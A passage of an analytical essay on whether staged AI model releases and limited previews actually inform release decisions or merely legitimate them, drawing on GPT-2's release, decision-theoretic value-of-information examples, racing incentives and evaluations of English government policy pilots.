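# Staged AI Releases: Do They Inform Release Decisions or Legitimate Them?

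## What a staged release is and what it can be for

A staged release makes an artificial intelligence model available in steps, each reaching more people or offering more capability. The last step is usually general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, often present the early steps as a precaution that lets them watch a small group use the model and then give the public a safer product. That account assumes that an early step could go badly enough to stop or delay the later ones. Policy pilots rest on a similar assumption, since governments run them at limited scale, officially to learn whether to extend them. While some trials help settle a decision, others accompany one that has already been made.

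### The forms

The term "staged release" covers several arrangements, which differ in what increases at each stage. A developer can train one design at several sizes and publish the weakest first, so that capability increases but everyone gets each version at the same time. In a limited preview, the developer gives selected users a finished model before offering it widely. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at exploiting security flaws for wide release; about 40 organisations got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A percentage rollout, a practice borrowed from ordinary software, switches the new model on for a small share of accounts, often chosen at random, and raises the share over hours or weeks. Nobody vets these users, and the accounts still on the old model serve as a comparison.

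Trusted access is a standing arrangement that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. It can look like a limited preview from outside, but it need not lead to a wider release. If the tier is permanent, there is no later release that its results could stop. OpenAI describes its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a framework based on identity and trust. People who verify themselves as security defenders meet fewer refusals. In April 2026 the company added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI held that such permissive models need more restrictive deployment, while its ordinary models could be released broadly.

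In the loosest form of staged release, anyone can use the model, and the developer labels it "preview" or "experimental". On a 2025 page for developers, Google said its experimental models were open to all users but not meant for production use. It said it published them to gather feedback, get updates out quickly and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". It declined to guarantee that an experimental model would ever become a stable one. By October 2026, Google was telling developers that they could use preview models in production, with billing, possibly tighter usage limits and at least two weeks' notice before a model was retired. The label indicates how far customers can rely on a model but does little to limit who is exposed to it.

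A staged release may also affect what the developer thinks it owes the public. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 as a preview, without documentation of its safety tests. After criticism, it published a six-page summary and promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was fully available, Fortune reported. Google denied having gone back on any commitment, but sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing it of violating safety pledges from a 2024 summit (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Much of the dispute is over whether a preview that the whole public can use counts as a release, which would make the safety report due.

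### GPT-2, where the term comes from

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" for GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, and a rough measure of a model's size). It announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but did not release it, because it feared misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. It published a much smaller version with a technical paper, and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. Anyone who has the weights, a file of the model's parameters, can run and alter the model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

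That first announcement contained no schedule of stages. OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in a May update, alongside the second model, and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models, so that people could assess each model's properties, discuss the implications and evaluate the effects before the next one was released.

| Date | Model released | What else happened at that step |
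|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withheld the full model, citing misuse |
| May 2019 | 355 million | OpenAI named the policy, shared the two larger models with partners and published sample outputs for research on detection |
| August 2019 | 774 million | OpenAI announced four research partnerships and first results |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | OpenAI released the full model and reported five findings |

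(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

For the May step, OpenAI said it had considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build equivalent models, what real-world use it had seen, how strong the legitimate demand was, and what outside experts advised. It set no threshold for any of these factors. Replication seems to have mattered a good deal, since the company judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter model.

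The partners' work was more specific. Cornell University studied how susceptible readers are to machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute explored what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon built probes for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's output after someone had retrained the model on specialised text. In early results available by August, 72% of one group of Cornell's readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. Detection software had an accuracy in the low to mid 90s per cent, while OpenAI thought that a working detector would need 99.9% or more. The company wrote that the research on persuasion made it more cautious. It still planned to release the full model within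 a few months, but said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could plausibly change the plan.

Before the last step of the release, OpenAI said publicly what kinds of results could change that step. This is a real concession that developers do not always make, but OpenAI did not say how bad those results would have to be.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*. Respondents in Cornell's study rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI cited the small increase between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. But Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to generate propaganda,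 and had built versions for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company conceded was not enough for a detector used alone. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not see everything. Its main finding on bias was that the field lacked standards for studying it.

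Compared with the August figures, this is a mixed result. Detection was still much less accurate than OpenAI had thought necessary, and the extremism study had confirmed that a feared kind of misuse was feasible. OpenAI gave two reasons for going ahead. Publishing the weights would help others detect GPT-2's text. And although other groups had released larger models since August, the company had kept to its original plan to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process". By then the last stage was partly a demonstration of staging itself. The credibility scores did influence OpenAI's decision, by its own account, and withholding the model would have protected few people when larger ones were already available. But it is hard to say which finding, short of a scandal, would have changed the decision in November.

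### How the meaning loosened

GPT-2's order of release made sense because nobody can recall published weights. If a model stays on the developer's servers, however, the developer can restrict it, change it or switch it off the next day. As leading companies moved to hosted models, "staged release" came to mean almost any release that began with limited access. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described it as release in stages or gradually over a predetermined amount of time, with the intervals meant for monitoring and research on harms. A predetermined interval ends on schedule whatever the research finds, and a leak can end it sooner. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

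Solaiman also noted that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. GPT-2's staged release took about nine months. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, from 26 June 2026 to the broad release on 9 July.

OpenAI now prefers the term "iterative deployment". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a cycle of releasing systems, learning from their use in the world and improving the safeguards, on the principle that developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. Under the 2019 definition of a staged release, what people learn from one step bears on whether and when the same model, or a larger version of it, is released more widely. Iterative deployment differs because the model is already out and the lessons are mostly applied to its successor. A company can practise it sincerely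 for years without ever reaching a point where the evidence might lead it to hold a model back. OpenAI does not use the term consistently, though, and its April 2026 post applied it to GPT-5.4-Cyber's start with a few vetted organisations, which looks a lot like an ordinary limited preview.

The two ideas came into conflict in a dispute over the GPT-2 release. In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that its caution in 2019 had been disproportionate to the model's apparent power, and came from a time when it expected advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, who had worked on the release, disagreed. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and was not based on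 a belief in a sudden jump. Brundage worried that if people concluded that caution over GPT-2 was a mistake, they would require overwhelming evidence before acting on concerns about the next model.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes, and he doubted that the changes between OpenAI's successive systems would be that small. If he is right, experience with one model is weak evidence about the next, which makes a trial of the new model itself more valuable. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them.

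### What a stage can be for

A stage can inform a go/no-go decision on the next stage. The word "trial" suggests this purpose, which matches ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews a process in which a developer reassesses the risk after adding protections and, if the risk is still unacceptable, adds more, halts the deployment or recalls the model. A limited release can inform such a decision only if someone is free to report bad news. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access over unflattering results.

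A stage can also serve the much more modest purpose of tuning a product whose release is already settled. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it planned general availability in the coming weeks, and that the preview would show whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. Such feedback can spare users many needless refusals. Google similarly said on its 2025 page that what it learned from experimental launches would inform "how" it released models more widely. If a stage can change only details like these, the release is a soft launch.

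Some stages exist to give defenders a head start. If a model finds security flaws quickly, the people who maintain software benefit from having it before attackers do. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, was based on this idea, and OpenAI's trusted access tiers have a similar rationale. GPT-2's staged release had the same aim over a longer period. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes it as an attempt to gain time to prepare for misuse and to let society get used to such models.

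A company may also stage a release because it lacks computing capacity. Outsiders can easily mistake this for caution, because a capacity limit and a safety trial can look the same to customers waiting for access. OpenAI planned to offer an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, and to limit it at first to some customers while it built up capacity.

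A developer may also stage a release because a government wants it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners before releasing it more widely, the first such advance request to an American company. OpenAI complied, but objected in its announcement that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. It then released the model broadly (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). For the company, such a stage serves to keep the government's consent, and it may do so even if nobody learns anything about the model.

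A staged release can also serve as legitimation, which means using a trial or its findings to make a decision acceptable, whether or not they influenced it. This purpose is the hardest to observe because no developer announces it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that documenting the reasons for a deployment both helps to justify the decision and signals compliance to regulators. Critics have also long suspected developers of seeking publicity. In 2019 some of them called the withholding of GPT-2 a stunt, because describing a model as too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. Legitimation does not require bad faith, since a rigorous trial with a good result ought to reassure people and thereby legitimates the release. It becomes a serious concern only when the public would have been given the same reassurance whatever the trial had found.

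One release can serve several of these purposes at once. GPT-5.6's preview was a response to a government request and a way to collect feedback on safeguards, and general availability was already planned. People inside a company may disagree about which purpose matters most, and a stage that began for one reason can continue for another, as happened with GPT-2.

A stage can also do good without producing evidence. Suppose that 40 organisations spend two months using a model to find and repair flaws in software that millions of people run, and that the developer records nothing about how they used it. The developer would know little more about whether to release the model, but those millions of people would be safer if it did. A plain delay can help too, if defenders use the time. Conversely, a preview that produces careful measurements may protect nobody, because the model is already public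 or the measurements come too late to act on.

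## When a trial stage can change a decision

A trial stage informs a release decision only if some result it could have produced would have led the developer to choose differently. This depends on what the developer would have done after each possible result, including results that did not occur. If the developer would have launched the model whatever the testers found, the preview did not inform the launch, even if the testing was excellent.

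### The value of information

Decision theory turns this test into a number. The value of information is the expected gain from being able to change a decision after seeing a result. To calculate it, take the expected payoff of the best choice after each possible result, average these payoffs according to how likely each result is, and subtract the expected payoff of the best choice now:

$$\text{Value} = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid r]\;-\;\max_a E[U(a)]$$

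Here *r* is a possible result, *a* is an available choice, such as launching or holding the model back, and *U* is the payoff. If the same choice is best after every result, the two terms are equal and the value is zero. Stanford University's *Value-of-Information* teaching notes add that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value as the loss that a signal could avert if someone used it optimally. This definition assumes optimal use, but a developer can pay for a valuable result and then ignore it.

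Suppose launching a model is worth 10 if it is safe and −60 if it is unsafe, holding it back is worth 0, and the model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Launching immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so a developer with no further evidence should launch. Now suppose a preview raises an alarm for 60% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones.

| What the developer has seen | How often | Chance the model is unsafe | Launching is worth | Best choice |
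|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | – | 10% | 3 | Launch |
| Preview, no alarm | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.9 | Launch |
| Preview, alarm | 10.5% | 57% | −30 | Hold |

Launching only when there is no alarm is worth 6.15 on average, so the preview is worth 6.15 − 3 = 3.15. Almost all of this comes from holding back unsafe models. False alarms reduce the value slightly because they lead the developer to hold back some safe models too.

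The preview is worth running if it costs less than 3.15, counting delay as well as money. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) applies this rule to companies' AI pilots and uses the value of perfect information, which is 6 in the preview example, as an upper limit on any pilot's value. If a pilot's information is worth less than the pilot costs, Srivastava does not recommend running it unless someone states an independent reason to do so.

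The same preview, with the same alarm rates, is worth nothing if the loss from an unsafe model is only 5. Launching is then the best choice even after an alarm, with an expected value of about 1.4. The preview has value only if the loss is between 7.5 and about 214. Above that range, the developer should hold the model back even without an alarm.

This gives developers of hosted models a reasonable argument for skipping previews. If they can withdraw a bad model fast enough to limit the loss to 5, they may as well launch and watch closely. The argument does not apply to published weights, or to serious harm that happens before anyone notices.

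The preview is also worthless if the developer has already committed to launching. *What is a decision?* credits the decision scientist Ron Howard with separating plans from commitments in 1966, when he described a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Most announced launches fall between the two, because a company can cancel but would face consequences such as broken contracts or embarrassment. In the example, launching after an alarm is worth −30, so a developer would still hold the model back if cancelling meant a loss of 20, but not if it meant a loss of 40. Each promise a developer makes before a preview therefore reduces the preview's value.

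Outsiders can't apply the test just by looking at what happened. In this example, a developer that obeyed every alarm would still launch after 89.5% of its previews, and would launch ten models in a row about a third of the time. An unbroken run of launches is therefore weak evidence that the previews were for show. A better question is what the developer would have done after an alarm, which is hard to establish unless the developer wrote it down beforehand.

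Even a willing developer may be unable to act on what it learns. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which followed the evaluation of one company's AI agent for five months, starts from the premise that evaluation is useful only if it leads to a repair that would not have been made without it. The evaluation produced new findings every two weeks, but the company changed the live product only three times. This suggests that repairs were scarcer than information, although the same pattern would appear if the company bundled many changes into each release.

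The rule for turning trial results into decisions also matters. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) used 123 past randomised tests at Netflix to compare rules for deciding which version to launch. They estimated that applying a new rule to the same kind of evidence would raise the cumulative return on the company's main metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

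### Whose payoff counts

The example so far uses a single set of payoffs, but a developer's payoffs seldom match the public's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, because many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and it is unclear whether existing liability law would make companies pay for them.

Suppose the developer keeps the whole gain of 10 but bears only a twelfth of the loss of 60. Its own loss is then 5, the case in which launching remains best after an alarm. Launching after an alarm is worth about 1.4 to the developer but −30 to everyone combined. The developer can read the alarm correctly, believe it, and still launch because launching serves its own interests. In this example, that happens whenever it bears less than an eighth of the harm.

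The developer's share of the benefits also matters. If users receive half of the gain, a developer that bears a twelfth of the harm would hold the model back after an alarm, so private incentives don't always favour release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of whether to publish model weights, argues that these incentives can lead a company to restrict a model too much or to publish it too freely. Controlled access protects the company's subscription revenue and its hold on users' data. Publishing can help it undercut a competitor or establish a technical standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

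A developer loses more by waiting when it has rivals. Suppose a developer bears a fifth of the harm, a loss of 12. With no rivals, it would hold the model back after an alarm, since launching would then be worth −2.6. But the preview is worth only 0.27 to this developer, compared with 3.15 to society, so it may lose more from even a short delay than it gains from the information. If a competitor would take customers worth 3 while the model was held back, launching after an alarm becomes the developer's better choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Competition can also weaken the public case for holding a model back, as it did for GPT-2 once other groups had released larger models.

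Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a closely related problem, how fast companies develop AI. Each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and gains by arriving before the others. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while under a common rule they would take 69 months. Gan took the 18-month figure from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, competition to arrive first accounts on average for 65% of the extra risk from racing. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it accounts for 44%. In this model, making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would leave a large part of the problem in place.

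Companies may also be willing to wait only if others do. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two such companies. When the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. They do stop if each can see at once that the other has stopped, but if the news travels slowly enough, there are outcomes in which neither ever does. A private preview has the same weakness, because competitors cannot respond to a developer that quietly holds a model back after an alarm.

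There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people raced each other in a game where unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress but could set the winner back. Falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe moves. The game is stylised, but the result suggests that a developer's response to bad news may depend on whether it is ahead when the news arrives.

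### A rule that ties expansion to results

Some software releases depend on results by design. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm for percentage rollouts that treats the rollout as a batched bandit problem. In such a problem, someone divides each batch of cases between options of unknown quality and learns from the results before dividing the next.

The company first sets a loss budget and a risk tolerance. The budget is the largest total loss it will accept from the trial, measured on a metric such as revenue or engagement. The tolerance is the highest chance it will accept of exceeding that budget, say 5%. The company also supplies its initial beliefs about the average results of the old and new versions, an estimate of how much individual users vary, and the number of users expected in the next batch.

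Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to update the estimates for both versions. It then estimates how much of the budget the trial has used. It can't calculate this exactly because nobody observes how the users of the new version would have behaved with the old one, so it uses the comparison group's behavior as a substitute.

Each stage also gets a share of the overall risk tolerance. With a 5% tolerance spread evenly over ten stages, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.5%. The algorithm looks for the largest number of users who can receive the new version while the chance of exceeding the budget stays within that limit. If the results follow a bell curve, this means solving a quadratic equation, which takes almost no computing time. The number rises when the evidence is good, up to half of the batch, because an even split gives the most precise comparison. If no number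 meets the limit, nobody in that batch gets the new version.

This approach lets trial results change the release decision, because bad results shrink or stop the next stage without anyone having to argue for caution. The company can also save part of the budget for later stages if it expects to fix problems along the way.

In simulations with a 5% tolerance, trials exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, and this held for several patterns of user behaviour. Li and colleagues also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated individual data. The schedule LinkedIn's staff chose by hand was roughly what the algorithm would have produced with a particular budget. This suggests that an outsider with the right data could infer from the pace of a rollout how much loss a company was prepared to accept.

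The algorithm has important limits as a guide to AI releases. It covers expansion only up to half of the users, and treats release to everyone as a separate decision. It also predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so it failed in a simulation where the effect of the new version kept getting worse. The effects of an AI model could worsen in the same way if criminals gradually learned to exploit it.

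The method also assumes that one user's results do not depend on which version other people have. Misuse badly violates this assumption. If someone uses a new model to defraud a stranger, the fraudster's engagement may be high, and the victim may be in the comparison group or not be a user at all. The method is also poorly suited to harms that take months to appear, or that are so rare that a small group would probably not show them. Li and colleagues allow a company to define cost differently, for example as the worst effect on any of several metrics. But someone would still have to measure the harm for each user and decide how much to accept, and a budget set in lost revenue reflects the company's payoffs, which differ from the public's.

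A result from a small trial may also not hold at full scale, as Srivastava illustrates with an invented example. A pilot that handles 300 refunds a day passes only because it is small. Even with no checks, fraud and error would cost $219,000 a year, within the company's limit of $300,000. At 1,644 refunds a day, the company would need to catch 75% of the bad cases to stay within that limit, but its reviewers can check only 600 refunds a day and would catch about 31%.

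### The case for tuning

This test is arguably too narrow, because tuning a launch that has already been decided can also be valuable. Mao and Bojinov (2021), in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, separate the benefit of improving a feature during its rollout from the benefits of withdrawing a bad feature and of choosing the best of several versions. In one LinkedIn trial, a new system for bidding on advertisements did well overall but left some advertisers with small audiences unable to spend their budgets. The developers traced the problem to a single setting, fixed it and launched the system.

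Mao and Bojinov estimated from 1,065 experiments at LinkedIn in 2019 that such improvements were worth about 20% of the year's rise in a main measure of user engagement. They counted only features that had reached half of the users, so the figure leaves out those that LinkedIn withdrew earlier. The estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is decent evidence that tuning alone can justify a trial.

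The value-of-information formula can cover this case, because how to launch is also a decision. Suppose the developer in the first example will certainly launch but can add stronger safeguards, which reduce the model's benefit by 4 and the loss from 60 to 20. Launching is worth 3 whether the developer always adds the safeguards or never does. Adding them only after an alarm raises that to 4.98. The preview is therefore worth 1.98 to a developer that will never hold a model back, and being willing to hold it back would add another 1.17.

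If the safeguards removed the loss completely, launching with them after an alarm would be slightly better than holding the model back, and a developer with safeguards that good could reasonably plan to launch every time. The objection therefore defends soft launches only if the safeguards work. A developer that relies on it has shown that the preview could improve the launch, but not that it could have stopped it.

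A head start for defenders is also useful when the launch is already decided. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a company that chooses in advance how long defenders will have a new AI model before attackers get it. A longer window gives defenders more time to repair software but costs the company revenue. Early access for defenders was best for both the defenders and the company, but the paper's estimates of the AI models' abilities came from polling a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Because the company sets the window in advance, nothing the defenders find changes the release date. A company could instead extend the window until defenders had repaired a set share of the flaws, so that the stage would inform the release as well as protect people.

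## What research on government pilots found about their purposes

Outsiders can seldom find out what a company would have done if a preview had gone badly. Government pilots offer better evidence because some produced results that ministers did not want, and academics outside government evaluated them and published their findings. Much of this research concerns England, where the use of pilots grew sharply after 1997.

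### The official rationale

The official purpose of a pilot is to test a policy while it can still be changed. Jowell (2003) set out this rationale in *Trying It Out*, a review for the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the British government. The review panel surveyed nine departments, interviewed officials and three ministers, and counted well over 100 pilots that were still running or had finished in the previous five years. Jowell wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for a rigorous evaluation before national roll-out. An impact pilot measures whether the policy has the intended effect, and a process pilot is used to find the best way to deliver it.

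Several of the review's 27 recommendations set conditions a pilot must meet to inform a decision. The review recommends that ministers pilot new policies wherever possible, state each pilot's purpose in advance, and let it finish before they roll the policy out. The people closest to the policy should consider keeping their distance from the choice of methods and the publication of findings. Departments need a way to adapt or abandon a policy in response to the results, and should count a pilot that exposes a bad policy as a success. The review also recommends against running a pilot when the policy and its means of delivery are already fixed, because the pilot would be redundant.

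Jowell suggested that departments commit to a timetable for publishing trial results. He did not recommend progression criteria, which are results set in advance that a policy must reach before it goes further. He wrote that in a purely rational world departments would publish their definitions of success and failure before a trial, but that in practice they would hedge these until they meant nothing. A timetable is a weaker safeguard than progression criteria. Although a department that has to publish can't easily hide a bad result, it can still decide afterwards that the result was not bad enough to matter, a freedom OpenAI also left itself with GPT-2.

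Pilots often failed to meet even these conditions. Some had no real chance of influencing a policy, typically because the governing party had promised it in a manifesto. Ministers who expected good results saw little reason to wait for them. Departments also gave trials names such as "pathfinder" and "trailblazer", which Jowell disliked because they imply success. One minister reported being offered a choice of such names. American states could more easily try a policy without any commitment to extend it nationally. Even so, David Greenberg and colleagues, whom Jowell cites, found that American welfare trials influenced how officials ran programmes more than which policies they chose.

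The American psychologist Donald Campbell had explained much of this in his 1969 article "Reforms as Experiments", which contrasted "trapped" and "experimental" administrators. Trapped administrators have promised that a reform will work, so they can't risk an honest evaluation of it. Experimental administrators have promised only to work seriously on a problem, and to try something else if the first reform fails. Both might commission the same trial with the same methods, but a bad result would humiliate only the trapped administrator. In the terms of decision theory, the trapped administrator's promise makes cancelling the reform less attractive, which lowers the value of the information from the trial.

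### Three pilots and their dates

Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine examined three large pilots that the Department of Health began in the mid-2000s. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, asked what the pilots were for. A companion paper, *Policy experiments* (2015), looked at why officials wanted rigorous trials and how they responded to the findings. Both papers draw on 31 interviews with officials, evaluators and local managers, and on more than 50 documents.

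Department officials helped choose the cases, and favoured programmes with extensive evaluations that they were comfortable discussing. These pilots should have been among the most likely to inform a decision, which makes them a demanding test of Campbell's pessimism. The evidence about motives is weaker, because the researchers could obtain few internal planning documents and did not use freedom of information law for fear of losing their interviews with officials. They relied largely on public statements and on what people remembered several years later.

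| Programme | Main evaluation | Government's commitment | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships for Older People Projects | Comparison with survey data, over 1,500 service users | 2006 policy paper treated the economic case for prevention as proven | 2009 |
| Individual Budgets | Randomised trial, over 1,300 people recruited | National roll-out announced in October 2006 | October 2008 |
| Whole System Demonstrators | Randomised trial, over 6,000 people | National roll-out announced in December 2011 | Headline figures in December 2011, papers in 2012 and 2013 |

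**Partnerships for Older People Projects** paid for local schemes to keep older people healthy and out of hospital. Twenty-nine partnerships of councils, health bodies and charities set up more than 600 projects. The department first commissioned a study of which kinds of project worked in which settings, but then wanted to know whether the whole programme was effective. By then it was too late to select control groups, so the evaluators built a comparison from a national household survey. The projects also differed so much that a single verdict would have meant little. Ettelt and colleagues report no separate announcement of a national roll-out, but the policy paper that promoted the pilots already said that the economic case for preventing disease "has been made".

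**Individual Budgets** gave people who needed social care money to arrange their own support, instead of using services the council chose. Thirteen councils took part. The evaluators randomly assigned people to receive a budget or continue with the usual services, and those without a budget could have one after six months. The evaluation ran from April 2006 to March 2008, according to Community Care's *Findings from the individual budgets evaluation*. In October 2006, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy. One of the researchers recalled being "fairly gobsmacked". Local staff then had to prepare to offer budgets to everyone while explaining to the control group why they could not have one yet.

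The final report, Glendinning, Challis and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Individual Budgets Pilot Programme* (2008), came out two years after the announcement. Budgets were less cost-effective and harder to introduce than officials had expected. Among 263 older people the researchers interviewed, those with budgets had worse psychological health and lower wellbeing than those with conventional services. When the evaluators presented their draft findings, some people in the room refused to believe them. The department then published a 40-page brochure that, in the evaluators' view, glossed over the problems.

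Lewis had some reason for confidence because early reports from the councils were promising. The trial was still useful after his announcement, since there was no settled method for calculating a person's budget, and officials learned about practical difficulties such as older users' anxieties. They could use these lessons to improve the roll-out, but whether it went ahead no longer depended on the trial's main result.

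The Whole System Demonstrators tested telehealth, which monitors symptoms such as high blood pressure remotely, and telecare, which sends an alert if someone at home may be in danger. Three areas took part between 2007 and 2011, and the evaluators assigned participants to trial groups by doctor's practice. The government had set targets for wider use of telecare since 2000. During the trial, the department also funded a network that encouraged other parts of the National Health Service (NHS) to consider investing in the technology.

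In December 2011 the department published headline figures showing fewer deaths and emergency admissions among telehealth users. It left out the researchers' caveats and added estimates of future savings that were not among their findings. The prime minister, David Cameron, called the trial "a huge success" and promised to extend the technology nationwide. A paper in the *British Medical Journal* the next year found statistically significant reductions in deaths and hospital admissions, but a second paper, in 2013, concluded that telehealth was not a cost-effective addition to standard care.

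Of the three programmes, this one comes closest to the official rationale, because the government announced the roll-out after the trial had produced partly favourable results. But cost-effectiveness was one of the trial's main questions, and the government went ahead before the findings on it were published. A press report at the time put the expected cost of installing the systems at £750 million.

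### What the pilots were for

Ettelt and colleagues identified four purposes in these programmes. Experimentation tests whether a policy works, on the assumption that nobody knows yet. Early implementation uses the pilot areas as the first stage of a national roll-out. Demonstration shows other areas how to carry out the policy, so it favours the most capable sites, which can make the results look better than they would elsewhere. Learning means working out how to run a policy whose details are unsettled.

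Each programme had several of these purposes at once, and they changed over time. Individual Budgets began as an experiment and became early implementation when Lewis made his announcement. The purpose also depended on whom the researchers asked. Managers in the telehealth areas had applied to show off their expertise and win money and prestige, and some had not expected to take part in a randomised trial. One official said the department had avoided the word "pilot" because pilots end.

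These purposes can conflict. A randomised trial requires the policy to stay the same throughout, but people learning how to run it want to fix whatever isn't working. Staff in the telehealth areas considered some procedures inappropriate but couldn't change them without breaking the trial's rules. Improving a policy and testing it may therefore require separate stages, or at least an agreement about which changes staff can make during the trial.

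Officials may have mainly wanted to promote these policies, but they still paid for trials that could embarrass them. Ettelt and colleagues explain this by the audiences that officials had to persuade. The Treasury, which controls public spending, asked for strong evidence of costs and effects, though it seems to have shown little interest once the findings emerged. Many doctors doubted the value of telehealth, and officials thought these doctors would respect evidence from a randomised trial. The department also wanted to avoid repeating an earlier evaluation whose methods critics had attacked.

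A rigorous trial persuades people because its results could go against its sponsor. Officials who used one to win an argument took a risk, and in two of the three programmes some of the results did go against them. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a trial's quality about whether the decision was still open. The Individual Budgets trial, for example, remained just as rigorous after Lewis's announcement.

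### Symbolic uses of evidence

In 1979 the American sociologist Carol Weiss catalogued the ways policymakers use research. They may use it to solve a problem, as the official rationale for pilots assumes, though Weiss found this to be rare. They may use it politically, to support a position they already hold. Or they may use it tactically, by pointing out that research is under way to deflect criticism or put off a decision, in which case the findings hardly matter. Jowell noticed that British ministers sometimes used pilots tactically, to delay a controversial decision until they had more money or support, or until the problem went away.

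The political scientist Christina Boswell, in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), distinguished two symbolic uses of knowledge. It can legitimise an organisation, by showing that the organisation consults experts and so deserves to be trusted in general, or substantiate a particular policy, by lending it authority against its opponents. Cameron's telehealth speech was substantiating, because it used the trial's results to defend a specific roll-out. Ettelt and colleagues concluded that, across the department as a whole, being seen to commission rigorous research was more useful to officials than the knowledge it eventually produced, which is closer to the legitimising function.

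The distinction affects what outsiders can expect to see. An organisation that wants to look responsible can publicise that it is testing something and may not need to mention the results, but one that wants to win an argument about a particular decision needs good results or a selective account of mixed ones.

A pilot can also change public opinion just by being run. *'Success' in policy piloting* (Checkland, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Robin Rogers-Dillon of American pilots in the 1990s that tied welfare payments to work. Rogers-Dillon argued that these pilots, whatever their results, made previously unthinkable reforms acceptable to the public. If this is right, a pilot can help bring about the policy it is meant to test.

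### The Vanguards

A later English programme shows how officials can call a pilot a success even when most of what it tested never spreads. In 2015 NHS England, the body that ran the health service, chose 50 areas as "Vanguards" to develop closer cooperation between hospitals, family doctors and social care. The areas had considerable freedom to design their own services, but NHS England also wanted standard models that other areas could copy quickly.

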